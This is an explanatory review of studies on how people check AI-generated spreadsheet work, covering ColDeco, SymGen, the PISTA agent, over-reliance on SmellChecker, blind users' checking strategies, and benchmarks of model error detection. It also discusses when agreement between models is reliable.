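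Gordon and colleagues point out that the person may find a mistake in the AI's answer or realize that their own request was wrong. For instance, someone who sees iced tea doubled in the drinks company's forecast may notice that they never told the agent when sales began. A good tool therefore has to show both the AI's arithmetic and how it interpreted the request.

### One formula in ColDeco

ColDeco, the Microsoft research tool for inspecting calculated columns, is meant for people who don't read code. In the example of the initials, the AI's code takes the first letter of the first, middle and last names and joins them. ColDeco puts this into words, and a user who wants more detail can split the new column into helper columns, which contain the intermediate results. Two of the eleven rows then look like this:

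| Name | Letter of first name | Letter of middle name | Those two joined | Letter of last name | Initials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Michael Fleming | C | M | CM | F | CMF |
| William Smith | W | EMPTY | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

"EMPTY" marks an error. The missing middle name causes an error in every column that depends on it, so William Smith gets no initials, even though the code found the W and the S.

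In a table with thousands of rows, a user might never scroll down to William Smith, so ColDeco also has summary rows. For every value, including those in the helper columns, it records simple properties, such as whether the value is blank, an error or a positive number. It groups rows with the same pattern of properties, then shows one row from each group and the group's size. Here it shows Christopher Fleming for the nine rows that worked and William Smith for the two that failed.

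This is a good way to find an error that affects a few unusual rows, but it is less useful when the formula is wrong in every row. If someone used ColDeco on the bad growth formula, coffee and juice would probably be in the same group, because all their figures are positive, and coffee's 20% would look normal. Tea and iced tea would stand out, but for reasons unrelated to the mistake. The user would have to notice from ColDeco's description that the formula divides by the later quarter.

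Microsoft has also built FxD, a debugger for ordinary spreadsheet formulas. It breaks a formula's calculation into steps, updates them as the user edits the formula, and uses color to show what each step changed.

### What 24 people found with ColDeco

In *ColDeco*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues tested the tool with 24 spreadsheet users, most of whom had at least moderate programming experience. Each person judged four calculated columns, with up to seven minutes per column. Two were correct and two had errors in a few rows. Participants had the descriptions and summary rows in all four tasks, but the helper columns in only two.

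People did well on the correct columns, giving the right verdict in 43 of 48 attempts. On the faulty columns they were right in only 20 of 48:

| Faulty column | Right | Wrong | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV shows, with helper columns | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| TV shows, without helper columns | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Book prices, both versions together | 11 | 3 | 10 |

The faulty columns were also more complex, which may explain part of the gap. Ferdowsi and colleagues blame time pressure, and tentatively conclude that people can diagnose generated code with ColDeco when they have enough time. A third of the attempts did run out of time, but 12 of the 32 verdicts people reached were wrong.

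Helper columns did not measurably help people find errors. For the TV shows, people did worse with the columns, though not significantly, and were significantly less confident in their answers. The code was a chain of conditions with the error in the last one, so users had to split the column four times to reach it. One participant said it got confusing to tell which of the new columns were relevant. For the book prices, five people were right with one version and six with the other.

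Average task times ranged from 3.4 to 4.7 minutes, not counting attempts that ran out of time. Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't compare times between the versions because participants were thinking aloud, so the study can't show whether helper columns save time.

Participants still liked ColDeco and, on average, rated its features between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness. Twelve ranked helper columns first, even though these hadn't improved people's answers. Eleven ranked the descriptions first and five the summary rows, with ties allowed. Several people found the summary rows hard to understand because the tool didn't explain how the groups differed.

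### Linking each number to its cell

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method for generating text about a table. A language model describing the drinks company's sales would normally write the numbers itself, and might misquote one. With SymGen, it writes a reference such as "coffee, April to June" where the number belongs, and a separate program fills in 150 from the table. A reader who points at the 150 can see which cell it came from.

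The numbers then always match some cell in the table, but the model can still refer to the wrong cell or write that sales fell when they rose. In a test on summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references were right. Searching the game's statistics for each number found the right cell less than half the time, because the same number can occur in many cells.

In the user study, 60 online workers each checked four basketball summaries against the statistics, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing a planted error, which the researchers made by swapping one reference for another with a nearby value. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of the 37 he scored. Pointing at the number showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

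Even though the links exposed such errors, people were no more likely to find them. They did work faster:

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per summary | 1.98 | 2.50 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

The time saved is useful because a person could check about 30 summaries an hour instead of 24 and catch the same share of the errors. The higher confidence is less welcome because people's answers were no better.

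The study doesn't measure how many errors SymGen prevents, because the summaries without links also came from SymGen. A model that wrote its own numbers would probably have misquoted some. Participants were checking sentences, and similar links in a copied table would not reveal missing rows.

There is some evidence that pointing people to the source is safer than giving them the AI's reasoning. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts that an AI was unsure about. Seeing only the AI's evidence and search results helped them when its judgment was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75% for those who also saw its written reasoning. Neither study used tables, but the results are consistent with those of Irons and colleagues,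 whose participants accepted most of the wrong answers that came with an AI explanation.

### An agent that stops for questions

Sabouri and colleagues tested PISTA, an agent that involves the user while it works, with 16 people. They designed it after watching eight people use their earlier prototype on a 15-minute task about restocking a food warehouse.

All eight liked being able to correct a single step, but they had complaints beyond the hidden formulas. Five were reluctant to edit a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later steps. Three wanted to ask the agent follow-up questions, and three had trouble turning their goals into instructions. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should question.

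PISTA has a feature for each of these problems. Before it starts, it lists its planned actions and choices, such as how to handle missing values, and the user can change the list. It then pauses at each step that changes data or formulas or affects later steps. It groups smaller operations into one step so the user doesn't have to approve every cell.

At each pause, the user can see an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. They can ask a question or request an edit to that step alone, and PISTA offers examples of both. If an edit affects later steps, the agent redoes those steps in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

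Suppose PISTA were building the drinks company's forecast and paused after doubling the half-year sales. A user who knew that iced tea went on sale in April could ask for nine months of iced tea sales instead, then compare the 90 in the new branch with the original 60. Someone unaware of the launch might read the same formula, find nothing wrong and continue.

PISTA builds on earlier designs for AI data analysis. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) let users edit the AI's assumptions either at each step or for the whole task at once. Sabouri and colleagues report that those users felt more in control when working in steps than when rewriting the whole request.

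### Richer explanations, but similar results

In the comparison, each of the 16 participants did one task with PISTA and another with a basic agent. The basic agent, which was PISTA without its special features, made all its changes directly and then summarized them. One task involved looking up product prices and coloring cells by cost, and the other involved weighting revenue by probability and removing duplicates. Most participants were graduate students, and the others worked in financial analytics.

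| Average per session | PISTA | Basic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Coded elements in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

People met about 42 of 80 requirements with PISTA and 40 with the basic agent. The paper calls these success rates comparable but reports no statistical test. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the difference has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the study can't rule out that PISTA helped a lot or made results worse.

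Across all sessions, the issue count was 34 with PISTA against 28 without it, again with no reported test. The count includes issues that the tool detected, so some of PISTA's lead may not reflect better checking by people. Sabouri and colleagues also recorded how many issues participants fixed, but they don't report the number.

The result for participants' explanations of the agent's work is stronger (p = 0.015). People said more about the procedure and the logic of the formulas when they used PISTA, while with the basic agent they mainly talked about errors. Knowing what an agent did is useful, especially for someone who has to maintain the workbook. But PISTA had just shown its users an explanation of each step, so some of them may have been repeating what they had read.

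Participants felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They also wrote shorter prompts, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. They needed fewer prompts than with the basic agent, which took 4.00 on average, though the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19.

Fifteen people used the branches, but only six used the feature that shows formulas and the cells they depend on. That is surprising, because hidden formulas were one of the main complaints about the prototype. Some people may have been satisfied with the explanation in words, which is easier to read, but they can't use it to confirm that the formula is right.

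### Does oversight require taking part?

Sabouri and colleagues argue that meaningful human oversight of AI agents in knowledge work requires "active participation in decisions as they are made", not just better ways to review finished results.

There is good reason to think that showing an agent's steps helps people find errors. If an agent chooses the wrong column in its second step, that choice can affect every later calculation, and the source of the problem may be hard to find in the finished workbook. A person who sees the choice when the agent makes it has only one step to judge and correct. Five participants said that PISTA's list of planned choices revealed discrepancies they would otherwise have missed.

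But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of taking part from the effect of having more information. PISTA's users could intervene during the work, and they also had formulas and explanations that the basic agent didn't provide. A fairer test would include a third version that did all the work at once and then presented the same formulas and explanations for review. If people found more errors with PISTA than with that version, the pauses that let them intervene would explain the difference.

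*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking a web-browsing agent's work after the fact. In the second study, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

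People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A tool that shows an agent's steps could encourage this mistake, because steps that seem reasonable can still contain a wrong number.

People can also exchange messages with an AI without evaluating its work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if their replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. When defects in the agent's code passed the available checks, people often missed them while feeling highly confident. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail.

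Someone who clicks "continue" at each of PISTA's pauses is taking part in the same limited sense. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, which also found that the method affected whether users encountered problematic actions more than whether they could correct them. The case for involving people during the work is therefore plausible, but neither PISTA's results nor these studies show that this is necessary or makes spreadsheets more accurate.

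### The tool that made people miss more

One PISTA participant trusted the tool more than the basic agent, so they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. They called this "a big deal" for using such a system in practice. Sabouri and colleagues see the greater trust as a benefit because it came from being able to inspect each step. But greater trust is only a benefit if people trust the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong, and the study didn't measure that.

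An experiment in *Spreadsheet Debugging*, by Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, shows how much harm this kind of trust can do. The researchers gave 59 online workers a spreadsheet for estimating the cost of an energy project, in which nine of the 50 formulas were wrong. One group had no help. Another had SmellChecker, a tool that highlights suspicious formulas based on features such as how many cells they refer to. SmellChecker uses machine learning but is not a language model. The researchers set up the spreadsheet so that the tool highlighted four of the nine errors and no correct formulas. A third group had the tool and warnings that it might miss errors.

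| | No tool | Tool | Tool with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of nine | 5.60 | 4.05 | 6.26 |
| Detection rate | 62% | 45% | 70% |
| Correct formulas flagged | 2.40 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| Minutes spent | 11.3 | 6.4 | 10.9 |

People who had the tool without the warnings found significantly fewer errors than people with no tool. Nearly all of them found exactly the four highlighted errors, then stopped. Together, the 20 people in this group had 100 chances to find an error the tool had missed, but they marked a formula that wasn't highlighted only nine times. They were also very confident that the tool had helped them find every error, although on average they missed more than half.

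This casts doubt on an assumption behind the ColDeco study. Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't include a comparison group without the tool because they believed ColDeco would obviously be better than no debugging help. ColDeco doesn't mark cells as right or wrong, so people may rely on it less than on SmellChecker. But someone who checks only its summary rows could still miss an error that affects every row in the same way.

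The experiment was limited to a single spreadsheet, and the researchers planted errors that the tool would miss, so the tool probably performed worse than it would in ordinary use. The highlighted errors also seem to have been slightly easier to find. On the other hand, people might have been more suspicious of a tool that also highlighted correct formulas.

Gordon and colleagues recommend directing users' attention to the most likely errors, as SmellChecker does. They also warn that people may rely too much on a co-audit tool if they don't understand how accurate it is or what it covers. Both points seem right, because highlighting can save time on the errors a tool detects but can also make the rest of the spreadsheet look free of errors.

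More information doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of an AI's advice didn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong. People who saw the richest display followed right advice 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the simplest display. They overrode wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 44% for the simplest display, though this second difference was not statistically significant.

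### Can a warning help?

The warnings in the SmellChecker experiment were effective. Before starting, people who got the warnings had to tick a box confirming that they wouldn't rely solely on the tool. When they clicked to finish, a message reminded them that the tool might have missed errors and let them keep looking. After seeing it, 57% went back to the spreadsheet.

When and where people see a warning seems to matter. Both groups with the tool had a manual that mentioned the same limitation, but the manual alone evidently had little effect. A warning can encourage people to look again, but it doesn't teach them how to recognize a flaw. The marketers in Virk and Liu's surveys missed many flaws despite a warning on every task.

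The warnings also led to more false alarms. People with the tool and warnings flagged about 9.4 formulas each, compared with 4.1 for people with only the tool. Of the 5.3 additional flags, about 2.2 were real errors and 3.1 were false alarms. That is worthwhile if somebody checks each flagged formula before changing it. Among people with more than a year of Excel experience, those with the tool and warnings found 7.1 errors and raised 2.5 false alarms, while those without the tool found 6.1 and raised 2.6. This suggests that experienced users may benefit most, but the subgroups are small.

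Across all participants, the warned group and the group without a tool did not differ statistically significantly, and both took about the same time. The warnings therefore prevented the harm from over-reliance, but the experiment doesn't show that a tool with warnings is better than no tool.

People also saw these warnings only once, in a task of about ten minutes. Someone who gets the same message every day may learn to dismiss it, and Mukhtar and colleagues acknowledge that frequent prompts could annoy users. A more specific message might remain useful for longer. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a co-audit tool should state which types of errors it can handle. For instance, a tool that applied only TEN's format rules could report that it had checked for merged cells and split numbers but had not compared any value with the source.

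## Does it help to ask an AI to check the table?

An AI that checks a table often finds real errors, but a report of no errors is fairly weak evidence that the table is correct. This matters most to people who have few other ways to check.

### How blind people check an AI's spreadsheet

Blind people usually use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. It reads a spreadsheet one cell at a time, so they can't glance over a sheet to see whether something looks wrong. An AI assistant can save them much of this work, but they still have to check what it did.

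Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, observed 12 blind screen reader users in video sessions of about two hours. Some analyzed inflation figures for 162 countries, and the others edited a mark sheet for 100 students. They chose their own AI tools, most often ChatGPT. All 12 checked the output, and the researchers identified five strategies:

| Strategy | What it involved |
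|---|---|
| Manual checks | Sorting, searching, filtering by color and reading single cells |
| The same AI | Asking follow-up questions, requesting its code or reasoning, or starting a fresh chat |
| Another AI | Giving the output to a different model, often one that describes images |
| A sighted person | All but one participant said they would ask for this help with visual tasks |
| Prior knowledge | Comparing the result with what they already knew about the data |

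The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them visual, such as missing charts, wrong data points, and missing or wrong colors in cells that Excel colors by value. About half of the visual errors went unnoticed. With so few people and errors, the study can't show which strategy works best.

Nine participants asked another AI to check, especially for visual tasks. Agreement between AIs sometimes gave people false confidence, because different models can fail in the same way. If a tool that describes images receives only a screenshot, it also can't detect errors that are off the screen.

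Seeing the AI's reasoning helped ten participants feel more confident. More confidence isn't necessarily good, since people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues accepted most of the wrong answers that came with an AI explanation.

Other research with blind people describes similar habits outside spreadsheets. In *Say It My Way* (2026), participants who needed to read something important, such as a medication label, preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. But the tools can disagree, as two apps did in *Misfitting With AI* (2024). In *More Than Just Access* (2026), one person caught a wrong measurement because they knew the subject, not because the AI had flagged uncertainty.

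### How many planted errors do models find?

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models one attempt each to find 12 errors planted in a computer chip factory's profit and loss spreadsheet. The test was part of a benchmark called FLARE. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors, and ChatGPT-4o mini found two. The average was about eight, or 67%.

The score in Thorne's study is close to the 63% of errors that Panko's students, working alone, found in a different spreadsheet. However, Thorne's score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that flagged every cell would have scored perfectly.

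The more advanced models were generally good at finding wrong references in formulas, but many models missed simpler faults, such as a unit price of 50 instead of 500 or the spelling "Decemeber". People, by contrast, tend to find most typing errors but far fewer errors of logic. If this difference holds more widely, an AI and a person should find more errors together than either would alone.

Thorne also tested the models on four planted errors in formulas that classify triangles. One formula was supposed to return the shortest side but returned the wrong variable. Models could earn one point for detecting each error and another for fixing it, and the best score was three out of eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had found everything in the factory spreadsheet, detected none of these errors, though its rewritten formula happened to fix one. No model found either of the two formulas that returned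 the wrong variable.

These models are now old, and researchers have since used much larger workbooks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 financial workbooks that contain planted errors and average 21 sheets. The instructions don't give the locations of the errors.

| Model | Cells needing a change that it got right | Workbooks it repaired completely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 12% |
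| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 8% |

One faulty formula can affect many cells, so the first column isn't a detection rate. The average workbook had 657 cells to change. The second column is very strict because it requires every cell in the workbook to be correct, including those that were right at the start. An analysis of Claude's failures across all the benchmark's tasks found that the main causes were inspecting the workbook too little and changing the wrong cells.

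Tracelight, which sells AI tools for Excel, measured detection more directly by planting 480 errors in 80 workbooks and asking AI systems to find them without changing anything. Its own product found 68%, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% and GPT-5.5 found 31%. The company has an interest in this result, but the errors were realistically sparse, with six per workbook among an average of 156,000 cells.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which probably find more errors. Still, a user can't assume that an AI's list of errors in a large workbook is complete.

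### A critic for misquoted values

Yang and colleagues studied how models misquote or leave out values when they answer questions about a table. They also trained a small model, which they call a critic, to detect these data referencing errors. The critic reads the table, the question and a passage from another model's response, then judges whether the passage contains such an error.

The critic had an F1 score of 78%, compared with 70% for the same model before training. F1 combines two measures:

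$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, the share of flagged passages that contain an error, and $R$ is the detection rate. The score is high only if both are high.

Half of the passages in this test contained an error, which makes the score look better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose the critic catches 78% of errors and 78% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 passages, half with errors, it catches 390 errors and wrongly flags 110 correct passages, or 22% of them. If only 50 of the 1,000 passages contain an error, the same critic catches 39 errors and wrongly flags 209 correct passages, so a person would have to check more than six flags for each real error it catches.

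False alarms are less of a problem when a program handles them. Yang and colleagues had the answering model rewrite any part of its response that the critic rejected, up to a set number of attempts.

| | Qwen3-8B | Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a referencing error, without critic | 14.0% | 46.0% |
| Responses with a referencing error, with critic | 10.1% | 30.6% |
| Correct answers, without critic | 77.1% | 49.5% |
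| Correct answers, with critic | 78.3% | 54.0% |

The critic helped both models, but most of the referencing errors remained. Yang and colleagues report a larger gain, up to 12 percentage points in correct answers, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the critic and was given the correct answer to each question. They treat this as an upper limit, since someone checking a new table doesn't normally have the answer.

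Another version of the critic learned from errors planted using simple rules, such as swapping a value with one from another row. It improved on responses similar to its training data but got worse on some unfamiliar ones, including questions about company financial reports. The same problem could affect any checker trained or tested only on errors that are easy to plant.

### Noticing an error and handling it

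An AI may still give a wrong answer even when it is told exactly which cells are wrong. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 154 questions about tables prepared to contain faults such as missing values, outliers and contradictory entries. The models could run code, and each answered every question with three versions of the table: the original, one in which the researchers had marked the errors that affected the answer, and one in which they had repaired those errors.

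| Model | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% correct | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors may have helped a little, but the gains were statistically uncertain. Repairing the errors raised accuracy by another 39 to 59 percentage points. The models could answer nearly all the questions once the table was corrected, so the difficulty was deciding what to do about the errors.

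The instructions were to correct a marked value if the table supported a reliable replacement, and to leave out the row otherwise. Suppose coffee's sales for April to June are missing from the drinks company's table. If the table gives 120 for January to March and a half-year total of 270, the missing value must be 150. Without the total, nobody can recover it from the table. A model might then count the blank as zero, making coffee's sales appear to collapse.

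The experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because people had decided on one correct way to handle each error, so a different but reasonable one could count as wrong. Even so, a user who tells an AI that a cell is wrong should check the AI's fix, or type in the right value if they know it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the order of the rows affected whether models noticed errors, even when the table's content was the same. When the models had to read the table without running code, they were more likely to find every relevant faulty row if those rows were near the end of the table or close together. For example, Qwen Plus found them all 61% of the time when they were at the top and 73% when they were at the bottom.

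Shuffling the rows and asking again can help an AI find more errors, as long as the row order doesn't matter. Researchers had Qwen Plus check 141 tables five times each, then merged its findings for each table. The merged lists included every relevant faulty row in 59% of the tables when the rows stayed in the same order, and in 79% when the order changed each time.

Shuffling the rows also led to more false alarms. Among 13 tables without any errors that mattered to the question, Qwen Plus wrongly reported a faulty row in eight when the rows stayed in order and in ten when they were shuffled.

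The researchers gave Qwen Plus the merged list of errors from the shuffled checks, along with detailed guidance on handling them. In the 111 cases where the list included every error, the model still answered 39 questions wrongly.

### When two models agree

Suppose two AI models each copy the same 1,000 values from a report and each gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who looks up only the values where the models disagree will miss any error where both models give the same wrong value.

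If the two models' errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 10% of the 100 values the first model got wrong, the same rate as anywhere else, so both are wrong on ten values. If their errors are fully shared, both are wrong on all 100. The table assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong value.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
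| Both right | 810 | 850 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 100 | 0 |
| Share of matching values that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

The comparison is very useful when the models' errors are independent, because the reviewer looks up the 180 values where the models disagree and only ten errors remain. When the errors are fully shared, the second model adds nothing, because 10% of the matching values are wrong, the same as before the comparison. The result still looks more reassuring, because the models agree on all 1,000 values instead of 820.

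Two results from Thorne's paper show how much the value of agreement between models can vary. In a version of the Wall Task with different prices, the correct brick bid was £1,622.40. Sixteen models got it right, and the results table lists four that didn't. Mistral and an older GPT-4 both bid £2,371.20, while Meta's model and Gemini 2.0 Flash both bid £1,996.80. Even so, a user who picked two models that agreed would nearly always have had the right answer, because the 16 correct models form 120 matching pairs and the other four form only two.

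In another task, 16 models had to work out from clues which of five astronauts did which of five jobs. Twelve gave the same answer, which was wrong according to Thorne. There are 120 ways to match five people with five jobs, so twelve models are unlikely to have chosen the same one by chance. Something they had in common must have led them to the same mistake.

Models can make the same mistake because of the request or the data they were given. If a user asks two models to forecast the drinks company's sales but leaves out the note about iced tea, both may double the half-year figure and arrive at 60. Asking a third model wouldn't help, because it wouldn't have the note either. In the ten-year company model that Poeltl and colleagues describe, the error arose because seven agents misread a question in the same way.

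An AI's earlier answer can cause an error to recur, as when Qwen3-8B kept leaving out the same cycling result. A fresh chat removes that answer, but the model and the table stay the same, so a new check can still miss the same errors. A single shuffled check found every relevant faulty row in about 45% of tables. If each table had the same chance and the five checks were independent, at least one check would find every such row in $1 - 0.545^5$, or 95%, of tables. The merged checks did so in only 79%, even though merging allowed one check to fill in what another had missed. Some errors were evidently hard for the model to find in any order.

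False alarms recurred too. When the researchers kept only the rows that at least two of the five checks had reported, the share of tables with every relevant row listed fell from 79% to 69%, while average precision rose only from 72.5% to 73.6%. If the false alarms had been random, this rule should have removed far more of them, so a second report from the same model adds little evidence of an error.

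Checking a table with different models is more useful because they don't miss all the same errors. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the cells affected by a wrong plus or minus sign, while GPT-5.2 corrected 20%. GPT-5.2 did better on double counting, correcting 57% of the affected cells compared with 40% for Claude Opus 4.6.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found a similar advantage when five models looked for faults in data analysis tasks. The best model identified 13 of 24 known problems, and the five together identified 20. A user can get this benefit by combining the models' lists of possible errors. Checking only the errors that several models report would miss those that only one model noticed.

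### Checks that use outside evidence

An AI's check is more useful when it draws on something besides a model's reading of the same table. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 check the response that mistook the Soviet Union's gold medals for silvers. Without the correct answer, Sonnet went through all ten countries, made the same mistake, and approved the list. When it was given the correct answer, it rechecked the Soviet Union's row and noticed the error.

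Sonnet had the table both times, so having the source is not enough if the AI has already seen a wrong answer. A user can instead ask a second AI to copy the values from the report without seeing the first AI's table, then have the spreadsheet compare the two copies. If the copies are on sheets called Copy1 and Copy2, the formula `=Copy1!C6=Copy2!C6` shows FALSE when one lists juice as 45 and the other as 54. The user still has to open the report to see which is right, and the formula won't reveal an error that both copies contain.

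Comparing the column's sum with the total printed in the report is a more independent check than asking a second model. The AI can write the sum as a formula, and the reviewer can look up the printed total. The wrong juice figure makes the two totals differ, so this check can reveal the error even if both models misread the juice row in the same way.

Running code also helps when the AI has to calculate. With the repaired tables, Qwen Plus answered 98% of the questions correctly when it could run code and 29% when it couldn't. GPT-5 Mini scored 97% with code and 37% without it. So an AI that rechecks a sum by writing out the arithmetic in a chat may introduce new errors.

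Recalculation also helped people in an older study. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) tested AggChecker, a tool that checks numerical claims in an article against the underlying data. When online workers checked two sentences, they found 86% of the wrong claims with AggChecker and 42% with an ordinary spreadsheet. Precision was about 95% with both, so the gain didn't come from wrongly flagging more correct claims. When workers checked a whole article for half the pay, detection fell to 56% with AggChecker and to zero with the spreadsheet.

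Recalculation can only check numbers against the rule somebody gives it. A program that recalculates the doubled iced tea forecast will get 60, because the arithmetic is correct.
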